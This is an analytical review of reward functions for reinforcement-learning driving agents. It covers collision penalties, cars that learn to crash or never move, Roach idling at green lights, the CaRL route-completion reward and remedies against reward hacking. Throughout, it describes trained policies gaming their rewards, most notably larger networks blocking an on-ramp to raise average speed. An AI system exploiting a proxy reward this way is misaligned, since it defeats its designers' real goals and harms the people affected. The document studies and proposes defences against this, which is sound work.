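The closest example of the blocked-lane problem in a trained agent is a robot arm that has to reach a goal among pillars. The reward in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) subtracts the remaining distance to the goal plus 0.05 points at every step. In preliminary runs, entering a pillar ended the episode, and a policy without an extra penalty for being near pillars ended up colliding in every episode. The researchers treated this as a failure to learn and let the arm pass through the pillars from then on. However, their final settings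 subtract only 0.2 points for each step inside a pillar, which equals four steps of the time penalty, without counting the distance penalty. If the preliminary runs used similar values, a collision that ended the episode subtracted that amount only once, and the policy may have learned to collide because ending the episode early gave it a higher total reward.

### Near misses cost nothing

A second flaw of a penalty applied only on contact is that it doesn't discourage tailgating or near misses, even when it is large enough to make the car wait.

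Suppose the agent saves two seconds of waiting by cutting in front of an oncoming car. At 0.1 points a step and ten steps a second, that is worth 2 points. If one attempt in a hundred ends in a crash and the crash penalty is 10 points, the risk lowers the expected return by 0.1 points, so the agent gains 1.9 points on average by cutting in. The penalty would have to be 200 points for the manoeuvre to break even. Even then, the agent would gain the 2 points without receiving a penalty in 99 attempts out of 100.

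*BXRL* (2026) reports a training run in which a PPO agent made this kind of trade on a simulated highway. In the first million steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, the rate had reached 0.85. The agent then began to speed up and collided more often, because the extra speed added more reward than the additional crashes took away.

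In the 2025 paper, Abouelazm and colleagues attribute the blocked-lane problem to this same lack of any penalty before contact, and argue that different weights could reduce it but not fully solve it. The derivation above only partly supports them. With discounting, a collision penalty above c / (1 − γ) is enough to make the car wait. But no such penalty favors a wide gap over a narrow one if both end without contact.

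Other researchers have added penalties for danger. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, penalised risky driving in a simple simulator and reported better results with several learning algorithms. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) subtracts the risk around the car from the reward at every step, so the agent gets guidance before it hits anything. In *How to Brake?* (2025) and *LA-RL* (2025), the reward combines time to collision with a penalty for short distances. The distance penalty covers steady tailgating, which time to collision misses.

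### A reward that charges for risk

In a 2025 paper, Abouelazm and colleagues propose a reward that ranks objectives and uses the ranking only to set the weights of a sum. Breaking a traffic rule subtracts 1 point per step. Progress and risk share the next rank and have a weight of 1. Driving style, which covers speed and lane position, has a weight of 0.25, and comfort has a weight of 0.0625. Each objective is scored from zero to one, so its weight is the most it can contribute.

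When an episode ends, a terminal reward replaces this sum. Arrival earns 50 points, or 25 if the car finishes too far from the lane centre, and leaving the road costs 50. A collision costs

50 × (0.5 + 0.5 × v / v_max)

where v is the car's speed at impact and v_max is 6 m/s. The penalty thus rises from 25 points at a near standstill to 50 at top speed, which gives the agent a reason to brake even when it can no longer avoid the crash. Running out of time costs nothing, because a car sometimes has to wait a long time at a junction.

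The new element is the risk term. It uses a function called a risk field, which surrounds other vehicles and obstacles with an ellipse of danger:

risk = [(gap ahead / desired gap ahead)ᵐ + (gap to the side / desired gap to the side)ⁿ + 1]⁻⁴

The exponents m and n are 2 or 4, depending on how the two vehicles are moving. When one car follows another, m is 4. If the cars are in line, so that the sideways gap counts as zero, the risk is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the desired gap, 0.06 at the full gap and practically zero at twice the desired gap.

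The reward applies this function twice, with a weight of 0.5 each time. The first uses fixed gaps of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The second uses gaps that grow with speed, adapted from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In their 2024 review of the field, Abouelazm and colleagues found no driving agent whose reward used RSS.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed RSS at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They wanted a definition of careful driving that engineers could verify mathematically. For a car that follows another, they assume the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating until its driver or software reacts, and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

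d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car, and ρ the response time. The rear car accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at b, while the front car brakes at B. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe gap is zero.

The 2025 reward sets ρ to 0.3 seconds, a to 6 m/s², b to 4 m/s² and B to 8 m/s². If both cars are driving at 4 m/s, the safe gap in metres is

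1.2 + 0.27 + 4.2 − 1 = 4.7

For a stationary obstacle the last term disappears, and the gap becomes 5.7 metres.

RSS requires the rear car to respond as soon as the gap is shorter than this distance. The car may accelerate by no more than a during the response time, and then it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The gap was still safe just before the response began, so even the worst case ends without contact. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues repeat this argument for each later dangerous moment to prove that the rear car never hits the front one, provided the front car never reverses or brakes harder than B. A larger B makes the proof cover more situations but also requires the rear car to keep a longer gap. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary.

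Converting the rule into a penalty removes this guarantee, because the agent can now accept more risk in exchange for progress. A car following at 4 m/s earns 0.67 points per step for progress. At half the safe gap, it loses about 0.4 points to the risk term, leaving a net reward of about 0.27. It would earn more than twice as much by dropping back to the full gap, so the reward still discourages tailgating.

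Where paths cross, the speed-dependent risk comes from time to collision. This is how long circles drawn around the two vehicles would take to touch if both vehicles accelerated towards each other as hard as possible. The risk is 0 at 7 seconds or more, 0.3 at 3.5 seconds, and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. When several vehicles or obstacles are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts.

### The test at intersections

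Abouelazm and colleagues tested the reward in CARLA at intersections without traffic lights. The agent used front-camera images and laser scanner data to choose a target speed and a position in the lane, and a separate planner turned these choices into a path. They trained the agent at seven intersections, with vehicles and obstacles placed at random, and evaluated it at three others.

The experiment compared three versions of the reward: one with only traffic rules and progress, one that added driving style and comfort, and the complete version, which also included the risk term. All three agents trained for the same number of steps. Light traffic had half the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles, medium traffic had three quarters, and dense traffic had the full number.

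| Traffic and outcome (% of drives) | Rules and progress | Plus style and comfort | Plus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light: collision | 42.5 | 35.5 | 19.6 |
| Light: off the road | 23.2 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| Light: success | 34.2 | 64.0 | 73.1 |
| Medium: collision | 55.6 | 53.9 | 30.5 |
| Medium: off the road | 17.7 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Medium: success | 26.6 | 45.5 | 60.6 |
| Dense: collision | 61.9 | 62.7 | 38.8 |
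| Dense: off the road | 16.7 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| Dense: success | 21.2 | 36.3 | 48.4 |

The abstract gives an average reduction in collision rates of 21%. Between the second and third versions, the rate falls by 15.9, 23.4 and 23.9 percentage points, an average of 21.1, so the abstract's figure is in percentage points. The relative reduction is larger, at 38% to 45%.

However, the table also shows more cars leaving the road. In light traffic the rate rose from 0.2 to 7.3 percent, and in dense traffic it rose from zero to 12.8 percent, an increase more than half as large as the drop in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues call the rise in dense traffic a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. The terminal rewards don't explain it, because the penalty is 50 points for leaving the road and only 37.5 for hitting a vehicle at 3 m/s. The risk term may be the reason,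 since it penalizes a car at every step it spends close to another vehicle, while a car near the edge of the road gets no penalty until it crosses the edge. Even if a road exit counts as badly as a collision, the complete reward still does better in dense traffic, with 51.6 percent of drives ending in one or the other, compared with 62.7 percent.

The risk term reduced collisions with little change in average speed, which rose from 3.26 to 3.47 m/s in light traffic and fell from 2.91 to 2.78 m/s in dense traffic. But both simpler rewards are cut-down versions of the new one, with the same speed-dependent collision penalty, so the experiment measures the benefit of adding the risk term but doesn't compare the new reward with other published ones. The collision rates are also given without any measure of variation between training runs. The agent still crashes in a fifth to two fifths of its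 drives, so it is far from usable.

### Whether the new reward lets the car wait

The experiment doesn't directly test what agents do when their lane is blocked. At most 1 percent of drives ran out of time under any of the three rewards, so the agents seldom waited until the end of an episode. The results also don't separate collisions with stationary obstacles from other collisions. However, the formula can be used to calculate the rewards for waiting and crashing in a blocked lane.

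A stationary car earns nothing for progress, and it still pays for missing its desired speed of 4 m/s. That term has a weight of 0.5 within driving style, which itself has a weight of 0.25, so each step costs

0.25 × 0.5 × |0 − 4| / 4 = 0.125 points

The risk term adds almost nothing if the car stops several metres short of the obstacle. Without discounting, an agent that waits 200 steps loses 25 points, as much as in a collision at almost zero speed. Waiting about 250 steps loses as much as a collision at walking pace, and waiting 400 steps loses as much as one at top speed.

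With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for an endless wait is 12.5 points, so waiting is always better than colliding. At 0.995 the penalty is 25 points, the same as for the gentlest possible collision. At 0.999 it is 125 points, and waiting longer than about 220 steps is worse than the gentlest collision. The risk term adds somewhat to the collision penalty, but by at most 1 point a step and mainly over the last few metres. Abouelazm and colleagues don't state their discount factor or maximum episode length, so it is unclear whether their agent would do better to wait. If episodes end within 200 steps, waiting is better with any discount factor.

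The penalty for waiting comes from the driving-style term, which ranks two levels below the traffic rules. The progress term is never negative for a stationary car. In their review a year earlier, Abouelazm and colleagues suggested calculating the target speed from current conditions, although they expected this to be difficult on real roads. Setting the target to zero behind an obstacle would remove the penalty, but the formula would have to change because it divides by the target speed.

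### A car that never sets off

Designers penalize standing still because an agent may otherwise never move. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) added a constant "living penalty" to a self-steering boat's reward for this reason. The penalty was set so that a boat perfectly on course at a tenth of its top speed would receive a net reward of zero when no obstacle was near. The collision penalty was 2,000 points before weighting.

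Without a penalty for waiting or a reward for driving, trained cars can end up barely moving. In *DriveMind*, baseline cars trained with only a 1-point collision penalty, using two different algorithms, averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h in testing, covered about 5 and 15 metres per drive, and never reached their destination. The earlier *VLM-RL* (2024) reports identical figures, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

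One of these agents collided in 1.3 percent of training episodes, the lowest rate among the 14 methods in the *VLM-RL* comparison, but its average speed was 0.01 km/h. No policy can do better than standing still under this reward, though the researchers call standing still a local optimum, which means only that no small change to the policy can improve it.

Another pair of baselines shows the effect of adding a reward for speed. LORD uses a model that compares images with text to penalise scenes resembling a description of a collision. Its cars averaged 0.08 km/h in training and collided in 9.5 percent of episodes. Adding a reward for speed raised the average to 18.1 km/h and the collision rate to 92 percent. Comparing collisions per episode exaggerates the danger of the faster cars, because they covered 817 metres per episode and the slower ones 5. Per kilometre, the faster cars had about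 1.1 episodes with a collision and the slower ones about 19. In testing, the version with the speed reward completed 67 percent of its routes successfully, while the original completed none.

But rewarding progress doesn't always get a car moving. Another baseline, ASAP-RL, is rewarded for distance, overtaking and arrival, but averaged only 1.25 km/h in testing. *VLM-RL* attributes this to a reward that may be too conservative.

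*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) rewards a driving agent for progress but doesn't penalize it for taking time. The reward multiplies progress by factors for speed, lane position, time to collision and comfort, then subtracts further penalties when the car comes close to a collision or to the edge of the drivable area. By this formula, a car that stops at a safe distance from an obstacle receives zero reward, however long it waits. The agent plans 3.2 seconds at a time, and a collision during a plan replaces the reward for the whole plan with −5. Progress within that plan therefore can't offset the penalty, but progress from earlier plans can.

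## A speed reward that blocks an on-ramp

The rewards described so far score a single car on its own progress. Researchers who control several cars at once often reward the progress of the traffic as a whole, and holding some of the cars back can increase that reward.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on a simulated highway with an on-ramp. Some of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, which speeds up when the road is clear and slows down when the car ahead is too close. The policy sets the acceleration of the others. The intended objective is a short average commute, but the policy trains on a proxy reward that replaces commute time with average speed. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reused the task and listed the reward weights. Both rewards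 give a weight of 1 to their main term, 1 to acceleration and 0.1 to headway (the gap to the car in front), so they differ only in whether the main term is speed or commute time.

Average speed is a common reward for this kind of task. In the merging task in *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (2023), for example, the goal is to raise average speed and reduce the stop-and-go waves that merging traffic can cause. Among human drivers, faster traffic usually means shorter trips. But some of the policies that Pan and colleagues trained raised the average speed by stopping a car on the ramp. The cars behind it couldn't merge, so the highway traffic no longer had to slow down for them.

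### How a stopped car raises the average

In this invented example, ten cars are on the road at any moment, eight on the highway and two on the ramp, and each has 1 km to cover. When the ramp cars merge, the highway drivers brake to let them in, and all ten cars average 15 m/s. When the first ramp car stops instead, both ramp cars stand still and the eight highway cars drive at 25 m/s. New cars replace those that leave the highway, but the ramp has room for only two. The commute measure is the average time the cars currently on the road have spent on their trips so far.

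| | Ramp cars merge | Blocked for 1 minute | Blocked for 5 minutes | Blocked for 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 15 m/s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Average time on the road so far | 33 s | 28 s | 76 s | 136 s |

Average speed rises by a third and stays there, because a car stopped on the ramp lowers it by the same amount however long the car has waited. The commute measure also improves for the first minute and a half, because the highway cars finish sooner. After that, the delay to the two waiting cars outweighs the time saved by the other eight, and the measure keeps getting worse for as long as the two cars wait.

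If merging traffic averages a speed of v and an unobstructed highway flows at V, blocking the ramp raises the average speed as long as stopped cars make up less than 1 − v/V of all the cars on the road. In the example, the limit is 40 percent. With three of the ten cars stopped, the average would be 17.5 m/s, and with four it would be 15 m/s, the same as with merging. Blocking the ramp therefore raises the reward most when the ramp holds few cars compared with the highway.

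A designer can also penalise waiting directly. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises merging cars more heavily the closer they get to the end of the acceleration lane, to keep them from stopping there, and adds a penalty for actions that lengthen the queues. These penalties bring back the problem of the blocked lane, where the penalty for waiting can exceed the penalty for a collision.

### Larger networks and sudden changes

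Pan and colleagues trained policies of many sizes on the on-ramp task. As the networks grew, the proxy reward went up, but at a certain size the true reward dropped sharply. Smaller networks let the ramp traffic merge, while larger ones blocked it. They call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. They plot the returns for each size but don't list the numbers. The policy they treat as trustworthy on this task has only 4 artificial neurons. They classify 7 of their 23 on-ramp policies as problematic, so training on average speed did not always lead to a blockade.

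Pan and colleagues measured capability by network size, the precision of the agent's actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. To vary precision in the traffic simulator, they rounded the accelerations to coarser or finer steps while keeping the network the same size. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

They tested nine proxy rewards in four environments: the traffic simulator, a pandemic, the control of a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and an Atari game. With five of the proxies, more capable agents scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. Four of those five showed an abrupt change, three in traffic and one in another environment. Greater capability did not have this effect with the other four proxies, although they were also wrong in some respect.

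The sudden drop matters more than the average trend to anyone testing a driving policy. A designer who tried the speed reward with a small network would see cars merging normally, and extrapolating from several small networks would not predict the blockade. The drop may be sudden partly because a ramp is either open or blocked, with little in between.

A larger network is better at maximising whatever formula it trains on, so the experiment doesn't show that more capable drivers are worse drivers. When later researchers trained a large network on commute time itself, it produced the shortest commutes of any policy they tested. Capability here means a larger network or finer control, not better judgement about traffic. The harm in this case is delay, and nobody in the study measured whether more capable policies crash more often under the rewards that Knox and colleagues audited.

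A designer who has to rely on a proxy often can't measure the true objective, so they wouldn't notice the true reward falling. Pan and colleagues therefore propose comparing each new policy with a trusted one to flag unusual behaviour, and they offer several simple detectors for this.

### Reward hacking as a loss against a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a trusted policy to define reward hacking. They wanted the definition to exclude rewards that were never sensible. An agent trained on the negative of the true reward, for example, will do badly, but nobody would say it had exploited a proxy. They also wanted the definition to specify how bad the result has to be, because a policy can be mediocre without reward hacking. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues counted a proxy as safe only if it was equivalent to the true reward up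 to scaling, which almost no practical reward is.

The new definition starts with a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. As this policy drives, each moment receives a proxy reward and a true reward. The correlation between the two is

r = average of [(proxy − mean proxy) / σ_proxy] × [(true − mean true) / σ_true]

where σ is the standard deviation of each reward during the reference policy's driving. A reward counts as a proxy if r is greater than zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

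The on-ramp task fits this definition. In human-like driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated, but the policy that blocks the ramp has a far worse true reward than the human-like drivers. Pan and colleagues, however, measured a negative correlation on this task. The results needn't conflict, because the correlation depends on whose driving supplies the data, and higher average speed no longer goes with shorter commutes once a car blocks the ramp.

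This dependence also limits the definition, because a high correlation shows only that the proxy is suitable for situations that the reference policy encounters. If a recording of human driving contains no crash, two rewards that differ only in their collision penalty give identical values, and their correlation is 1. A negligible penalty for crashing, like the one in the 2017 CARLA paper, would therefore not lower the correlation.

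### A penalty for unfamiliar situations

Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy spends more time in situations that are rare for the reference policy. They maximise

proxy return − λ × √χ²

The χ² (chi-squared) term measures how much the two policies' driving differs. For every combination of situation and action, it divides the share of time the new policy spends there by the reference policy's share. It then averages this ratio over the new policy's driving and subtracts 1, so two policies that drive identically have a χ² of 0.

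Suppose the reference policy stands still on the ramp in one moment in 1,000 and the new policy does so in one in 10, and both divide their remaining time in the same proportions. Then χ² is 9.8 and its square root is 3.1. If the reference policy stood still in only one moment in 100,000, the square root would be 32.

The theory sets the weight λ to σ_proxy × √(1 − r²), so the penalty gets heavier as the correlation weakens. With r = 0.8, the weight is 0.6 standard deviations of the proxy reward, and the two penalties in the example are about 1.9 and 19 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the average proxy reward rises by more than the penalty, the true reward has risen too. The proof doesn't show that any policy can achieve this, and it covers only policies that do only things the reference policy sometimes does.

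A common alternative, used in training chatbots, compares only the actions the two policies would choose in the same situation. But small differences can add up. A car that brakes slightly harder than a human at every step may end up stopped, so Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations each policy reaches.

They can't calculate the ratio exactly in a large simulation, so they train a second network to distinguish the new policy's driving from the reference policy's. The algorithm estimates the ratio from this network's output and subtracts a corresponding amount from the reward at each step. They cap this amount because very large values make training unstable.

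### The traffic results

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the reference policy, a neural network, to imitate the standard model of human driving. Every new policy started as a copy of it and had four layers of 512 units. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, from five training runs. All values are negative, and values closer to zero mean shorter commutes.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
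|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| With a χ² penalty on actions only | −1.29 |
| With a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on commute time | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, training on average speed made the true reward 25 times worse, even though the policy started out driving like a human. With the better penalty, training on average speed produced 84 percent of the improvement that training directly on commute time would have brought. Average speed is therefore a useful reward as long as the cars keep driving roughly as people do. The penalty on actions alone did nearly as well in traffic, but it improved little or not at all on the reference policy in the pandemic and blood-sugar tasks.

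These results depend on λ. At 0.00001, the median was −54.35, so the penalty was too weak to prevent the blockade. At 0.00002, the median was −1.35, but the standard deviation was 30.28, so at least one of the five runs still scored very poorly. The best λ was 0.00004. Heavier penalties kept the policy closer to the reference and gave smaller gains, with −1.38 at 0.0001 and −1.85 at 0.0002.

The standard deviation of the proxy was about 0.0002, so the best λ was a fifth of it. According to the formula, that weight is right only if the correlation is about 0.98. A designer who doesn't know the correlation could set λ to the full standard deviation, the largest value the formula can give. In this task, that setting would still have beaten the reference policy by 19 percent.

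Laidlaw and colleagues chose their training settings mainly to ensure that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the remedy, but it can't show how often a speed reward leads to a blocked ramp. They also used only one network size for the traffic task, so their results confirm that the blockade happens but don't retest the effect of capability.

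### The 2026 criticism

Liu and colleagues repeated the traffic task with five training runs per method and raised two main objections. The first is that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best λ, which a designer who needs a proxy can't do. This objection applies to the −1.15 in the table but less to the general finding, since every λ from 0.00004 to 0.0002 beat the reference policy.

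The second objection concerns the network that estimates how unusual the driving is. Liu and colleagues found that it received too little training in each round, so its estimates were poor and the policy still reached situations that the reference policy never visits, which the proof doesn't cover. When they trained this network more thoroughly and changed nothing else, the policy spent much less time in those situations.

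They also propose a different objective, which trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of all the reward functions that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting formula is again the proxy reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy, but the penalty has more weight. With a correlation of 0.3, the value they settled on for traffic, the weight is 3.2 standard deviations of the proxy, compared with 0.95 in the earlier formula. The penalty is slightly smaller before weighting, because they subtract the square of the average proxy reward (in standard deviations) from χ² before taking the square root.

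In a second version, the policy trains against the worst weighting of known features such as speed, acceleration and headway. A designer can see which weighting would hurt a policy most. This version lost some of its advantage when the test used commute time, a feature missing from its training.

Both versions had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is not very surprising, because the new method maximises worst-case return. Liu and colleagues had to choose a correlation without knowing the real one, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. This avoids using the true reward, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation yet.

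## Waiting at green lights, and a reward based on route completion

Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, a popular driving agent for the CARLA simulator, and found that some of the trained cars stopped at traffic lights and stayed there after the light turned green, even with nothing in their way. They attributed this to the reward and designed a new one in which a car earns points only by completing its route.

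### Roach's reward

In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) trained Roach so that camera-based agents could learn by imitating it. Roach's own input is a top-down image of the road, the route, the traffic lights and the other road users, drawn from the simulator's exact data rather than taken from a camera. Its reward at each step is the sum of five terms.

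| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1, minus a sixth of the difference (in m/s) between actual and desired speed |
| Position | −0.5 for each metre from the lane centre |
| Heading | −1 for each radian away from the lane's direction |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering changes noticeably from the previous step |
| End of episode | −1 minus the speed in m/s for a collision, red light or stop sign; −1 for leaving the route or standing still for more than 90 seconds |

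Hand-written rules set the desired speed. A hazard detector checks for vehicles, pedestrians, red lights and stop signs ahead. If it detects none, the desired speed is 6 m/s (22 km/h). If it detects one, the desired speed falls to zero as the car approaches it.

Zhang and colleagues report that the speed term helped training substantially, but that the detector's mistakes affect how Roach drives. Roach slows down on highways for vehicles in neighbouring lanes, because the detector treated them as obstacles during training. It also tends to collide after right turns, because the detector covers a sector of only about 40 degrees and misses road users to the right.

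Jaeger and colleagues argue that rules of this kind put an upper limit on performance, because the reward treats the rules' decisions as optimal. But the limit can't be strict, because in the 2021 tests Roach averaged a driving score of 85 over 76 routes, while the rule-based driver that supplied its hazard detector scored 78. The rule-based driver often waited too long at junctions, missed the green light and then ran the red.

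### Why waiting at a green light pays

At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full point for speed at every step. When the light turns green, the desired speed rises to 6 m/s and the stationary car earns nothing. If it waits through the green light, it earns a point per step again at the next red, with no risk of a collision. According to Jaeger and colleagues, lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green for a short time.

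Suppose a light is red for 40 seconds and green for 10 (these timings are invented), and the simulator takes ten steps a second. A car that never leaves collects 400 points per cycle out of a possible 500. A car that drives on might earn 0.9 points a step after small deductions for position, heading and steering, but a crash at 6 m/s loses it 7 points and ends the episode. The table applies Roach's discount factor of 0.99. Its last column gives the average time the car would have to drive between crashes for driving on to be worth as much as waiting.

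| Green time left | Return from waiting | Break-even time between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 36 | 8 s |
| 5 s | 60 | 22 s |
| 2 s | 81 | 95 s |

The calculation leaves out the time needed to get up to speed and any red lights further along the route. A car that never crashed would have a return of 90, which is higher than the return from waiting in any row. Driving without crashing is therefore the better policy under this reward, but an agent that still crashes often gets a higher return by waiting at green lights. This is consistent with what Jaeger and colleagues observed. Their example of a car stopped at a green light comes from early in training, after roughly 2 million samples (simulator steps), and the behavior later disappeared in many of their training runs.

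The rule that ends an episode after 90 seconds at a standstill does little to prevent waiting at green lights. With this discount factor, a reward or penalty 90 seconds in the future counts for about a ten-thousandth of its value, and Roach's inputs don't include how long the car has been waiting.

Some of the habit survived to the end of training. One fully trained car approached a green light at 4 m/s, slowed to 3 m/s, and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that the car was trying to catch the next red light. This is plausible because the speed term is 0.67 at 4 m/s on a clear road, so the car earned less per step by driving than it would have at a red light.

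Zhang and colleagues had already run into a more extreme version of the problem. When they trained with an ordinary form of PPO, the car got stuck in a policy of never moving. They solved this by changing the training algorithm rather than the reward. When an episode ended because the car had stood still for too long, the new algorithm made acceleration more likely in situations like those of the last 100 steps. After a collision or a red-light violation, it made slowing down more likely.

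### Paying for the route

The reward that Jaeger and colleagues propose in *CaRL* is the product introduced at the start:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

As before, RC is the progress made in the step, the p's are soft penalty factors, and T is the terminal penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light. An episode ends if the car collides, leaves the road, runs a red light or a stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from the route, or stands still for more than 90 seconds. The soft factors in CARLA are as follows.

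| Condition | Factor | How long it applies |
|---|---|---|
| On the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | 0 | One step |
| Off the lane centre, outside junctions | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking | One step |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it | One step |
| On course to hit something within a second | 0.5 | 500 steps (50 s) |
| Uncomfortable driving | Falls from 1 to 0.5 with the number of limits exceeded, out of six | 500 steps (50 s) |

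Jaeger and colleagues state three principles behind the design. First, the total reward should be finite, so that no agent can collect it forever at a traffic light. Second, the reward should specify what the car has to achieve, not how to drive. Third, the best policy under the reward should also be the best under the metric used to evaluate the agent.

The second principle addresses another fault in Roach's training. A route planner chooses the car's lane in advance, and the episode ends if the car strays 3.5 metres from that lane's centre. Roach therefore has to change lanes at fixed points even when another vehicle is in the way, and it often drives into that vehicle instead of waiting. The new reward lets the agent pick its own lane. It doesn't fully follow the principle, because its lane-centre factor still specifies how the agent should drive. Jaeger and colleagues kept that factor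 because without it the agent had no concept of lanes and drove unnaturally.

Under the route-completion reward, a car has no reason to wait at a green light until it turns red, because it earns nothing while standing still. The blocked-lane problem also disappears, since the car loses 1 point for a collision but none for waiting. Only discounting gives the car a reason to hurry.

### The tests in CARLA

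Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards on 36 routes, each one to two kilometres long with 5 to 21 staged hazards. They gave the agents exact information about their surroundings, so the tests measure decisions rather than perception. They also varied the mini-batch size, the number of samples PPO uses for each network update. Large mini-batches matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. The figures are mean driving scores out of 100 over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

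| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, the agent trained on Roach's reward didn't drive at all on many routes, since a parked car keeps a perfect position and heading. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth learning and make it easier to get stuck in a mediocre policy. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent needed more training. They enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much data before each round of updates, so if the total amount of data stayed the same, as their settings suggest, the agent received only a quarter as many updates.

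With each reward at its better setting, the scores are 38 against 34, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with Roach's reward, so the new reward isn't clearly better in a short training run. Its advantage is that it still works with large mini-batches, which lets training use far more data. With 300 million samples and a mini-batch of 16,384, the score rose to 64. The resulting agent is also called CaRL.

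| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completed | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| PlanT | Imitation | 62 | 96% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 0.45 | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% | 0.97 | 2.55 |

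PDM-Lite receives information about which staged hazard is coming and has special rules for some of them, which no car on a real road could have. It also drives more slowly than CaRL, averaging 12.5 km/h compared with 16.4 km/h.

The 42-point gap between CaRL and Roach doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because CaRL also had 30 times as much training data, better training settings, a slightly different network and a view reaching 78 metres ahead instead of 30. Nobody trained an agent on Roach's reward at CaRL's scale.

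If the collision figures are per kilometre, the usual unit in CARLA, CaRL collides with another vehicle about once every 2.8 km. These routes are full of deliberate hazards, and CARLA counts a collision against the agent even when another car runs a red light and hits it from behind. Such collisions and missed highway exits are CaRL's two most common failures.

### A crash halfway is still worth 49 points

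The preference comparison that Knox and colleagues applied to older rewards is simple here. A complete route is worth 100 points and a collision subtracts 1, so a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway receives 49, while a parked car receives 0. The appendix to *CaRL* confirms this scale, describing the rewards over an episode as adding up to between 0 and 100.

The new reward has the same fault as seven of the nine rewards in the audit. On a one-kilometre route, the length that Jaeger and colleagues used for training, a car earns back the collision penalty in 10 metres. Roach's reward and CARLA's driving score have the fault too. Under Roach's reward, driving half a kilometre at 6 m/s earns up to 833 points, and the crash at the end subtracts 7. For CARLA's driving score, *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) gives a factor of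 0.6 per collision, so a car that completes half a route and crashes once scores 30.

The reward is therefore plainly wrong as a description of what people want from a car. If people used it alone to decide whether a car should be on the road, they would approve one that crashed on every trip.

Jaeger and colleagues use the route completion reward for a narrower purpose, to train an agent that is going to drive in any case. They keep the terminal penalty small so that an untrained agent isn't punished for setting off. The main deterrent is that a crash ends the episode, so the agent can't earn the rest of the reward. An agent that can finish the route gets 100 points for doing so and 49 for crashing halfway, which gives it a good reason not to crash.

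This defence is sound, but the deterrent is weaker than a loss of 51 points suggests. As with the 2017 CARLA reward, the loss shrinks towards the end of the route, and a car that crashes 10 metres before the finish loses only 2 points. Discounting reduces the loss much earlier. The paper does not give the following figures, but they can be calculated from its published settings. At 16.4 km/h on a one-kilometre route, a car earns about 0.046 points per step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 all its future progress is worth about 4.6 points. With the collision penalty included, a crash therefore loses the car 5.6 points, not 51. Waiting two seconds for a gap in traffic loses it 0.83 points, because the wait delays all later progress. Based on progress and the collision penalty alone, the car should wait only if the chance of a crash is above 15 percent.

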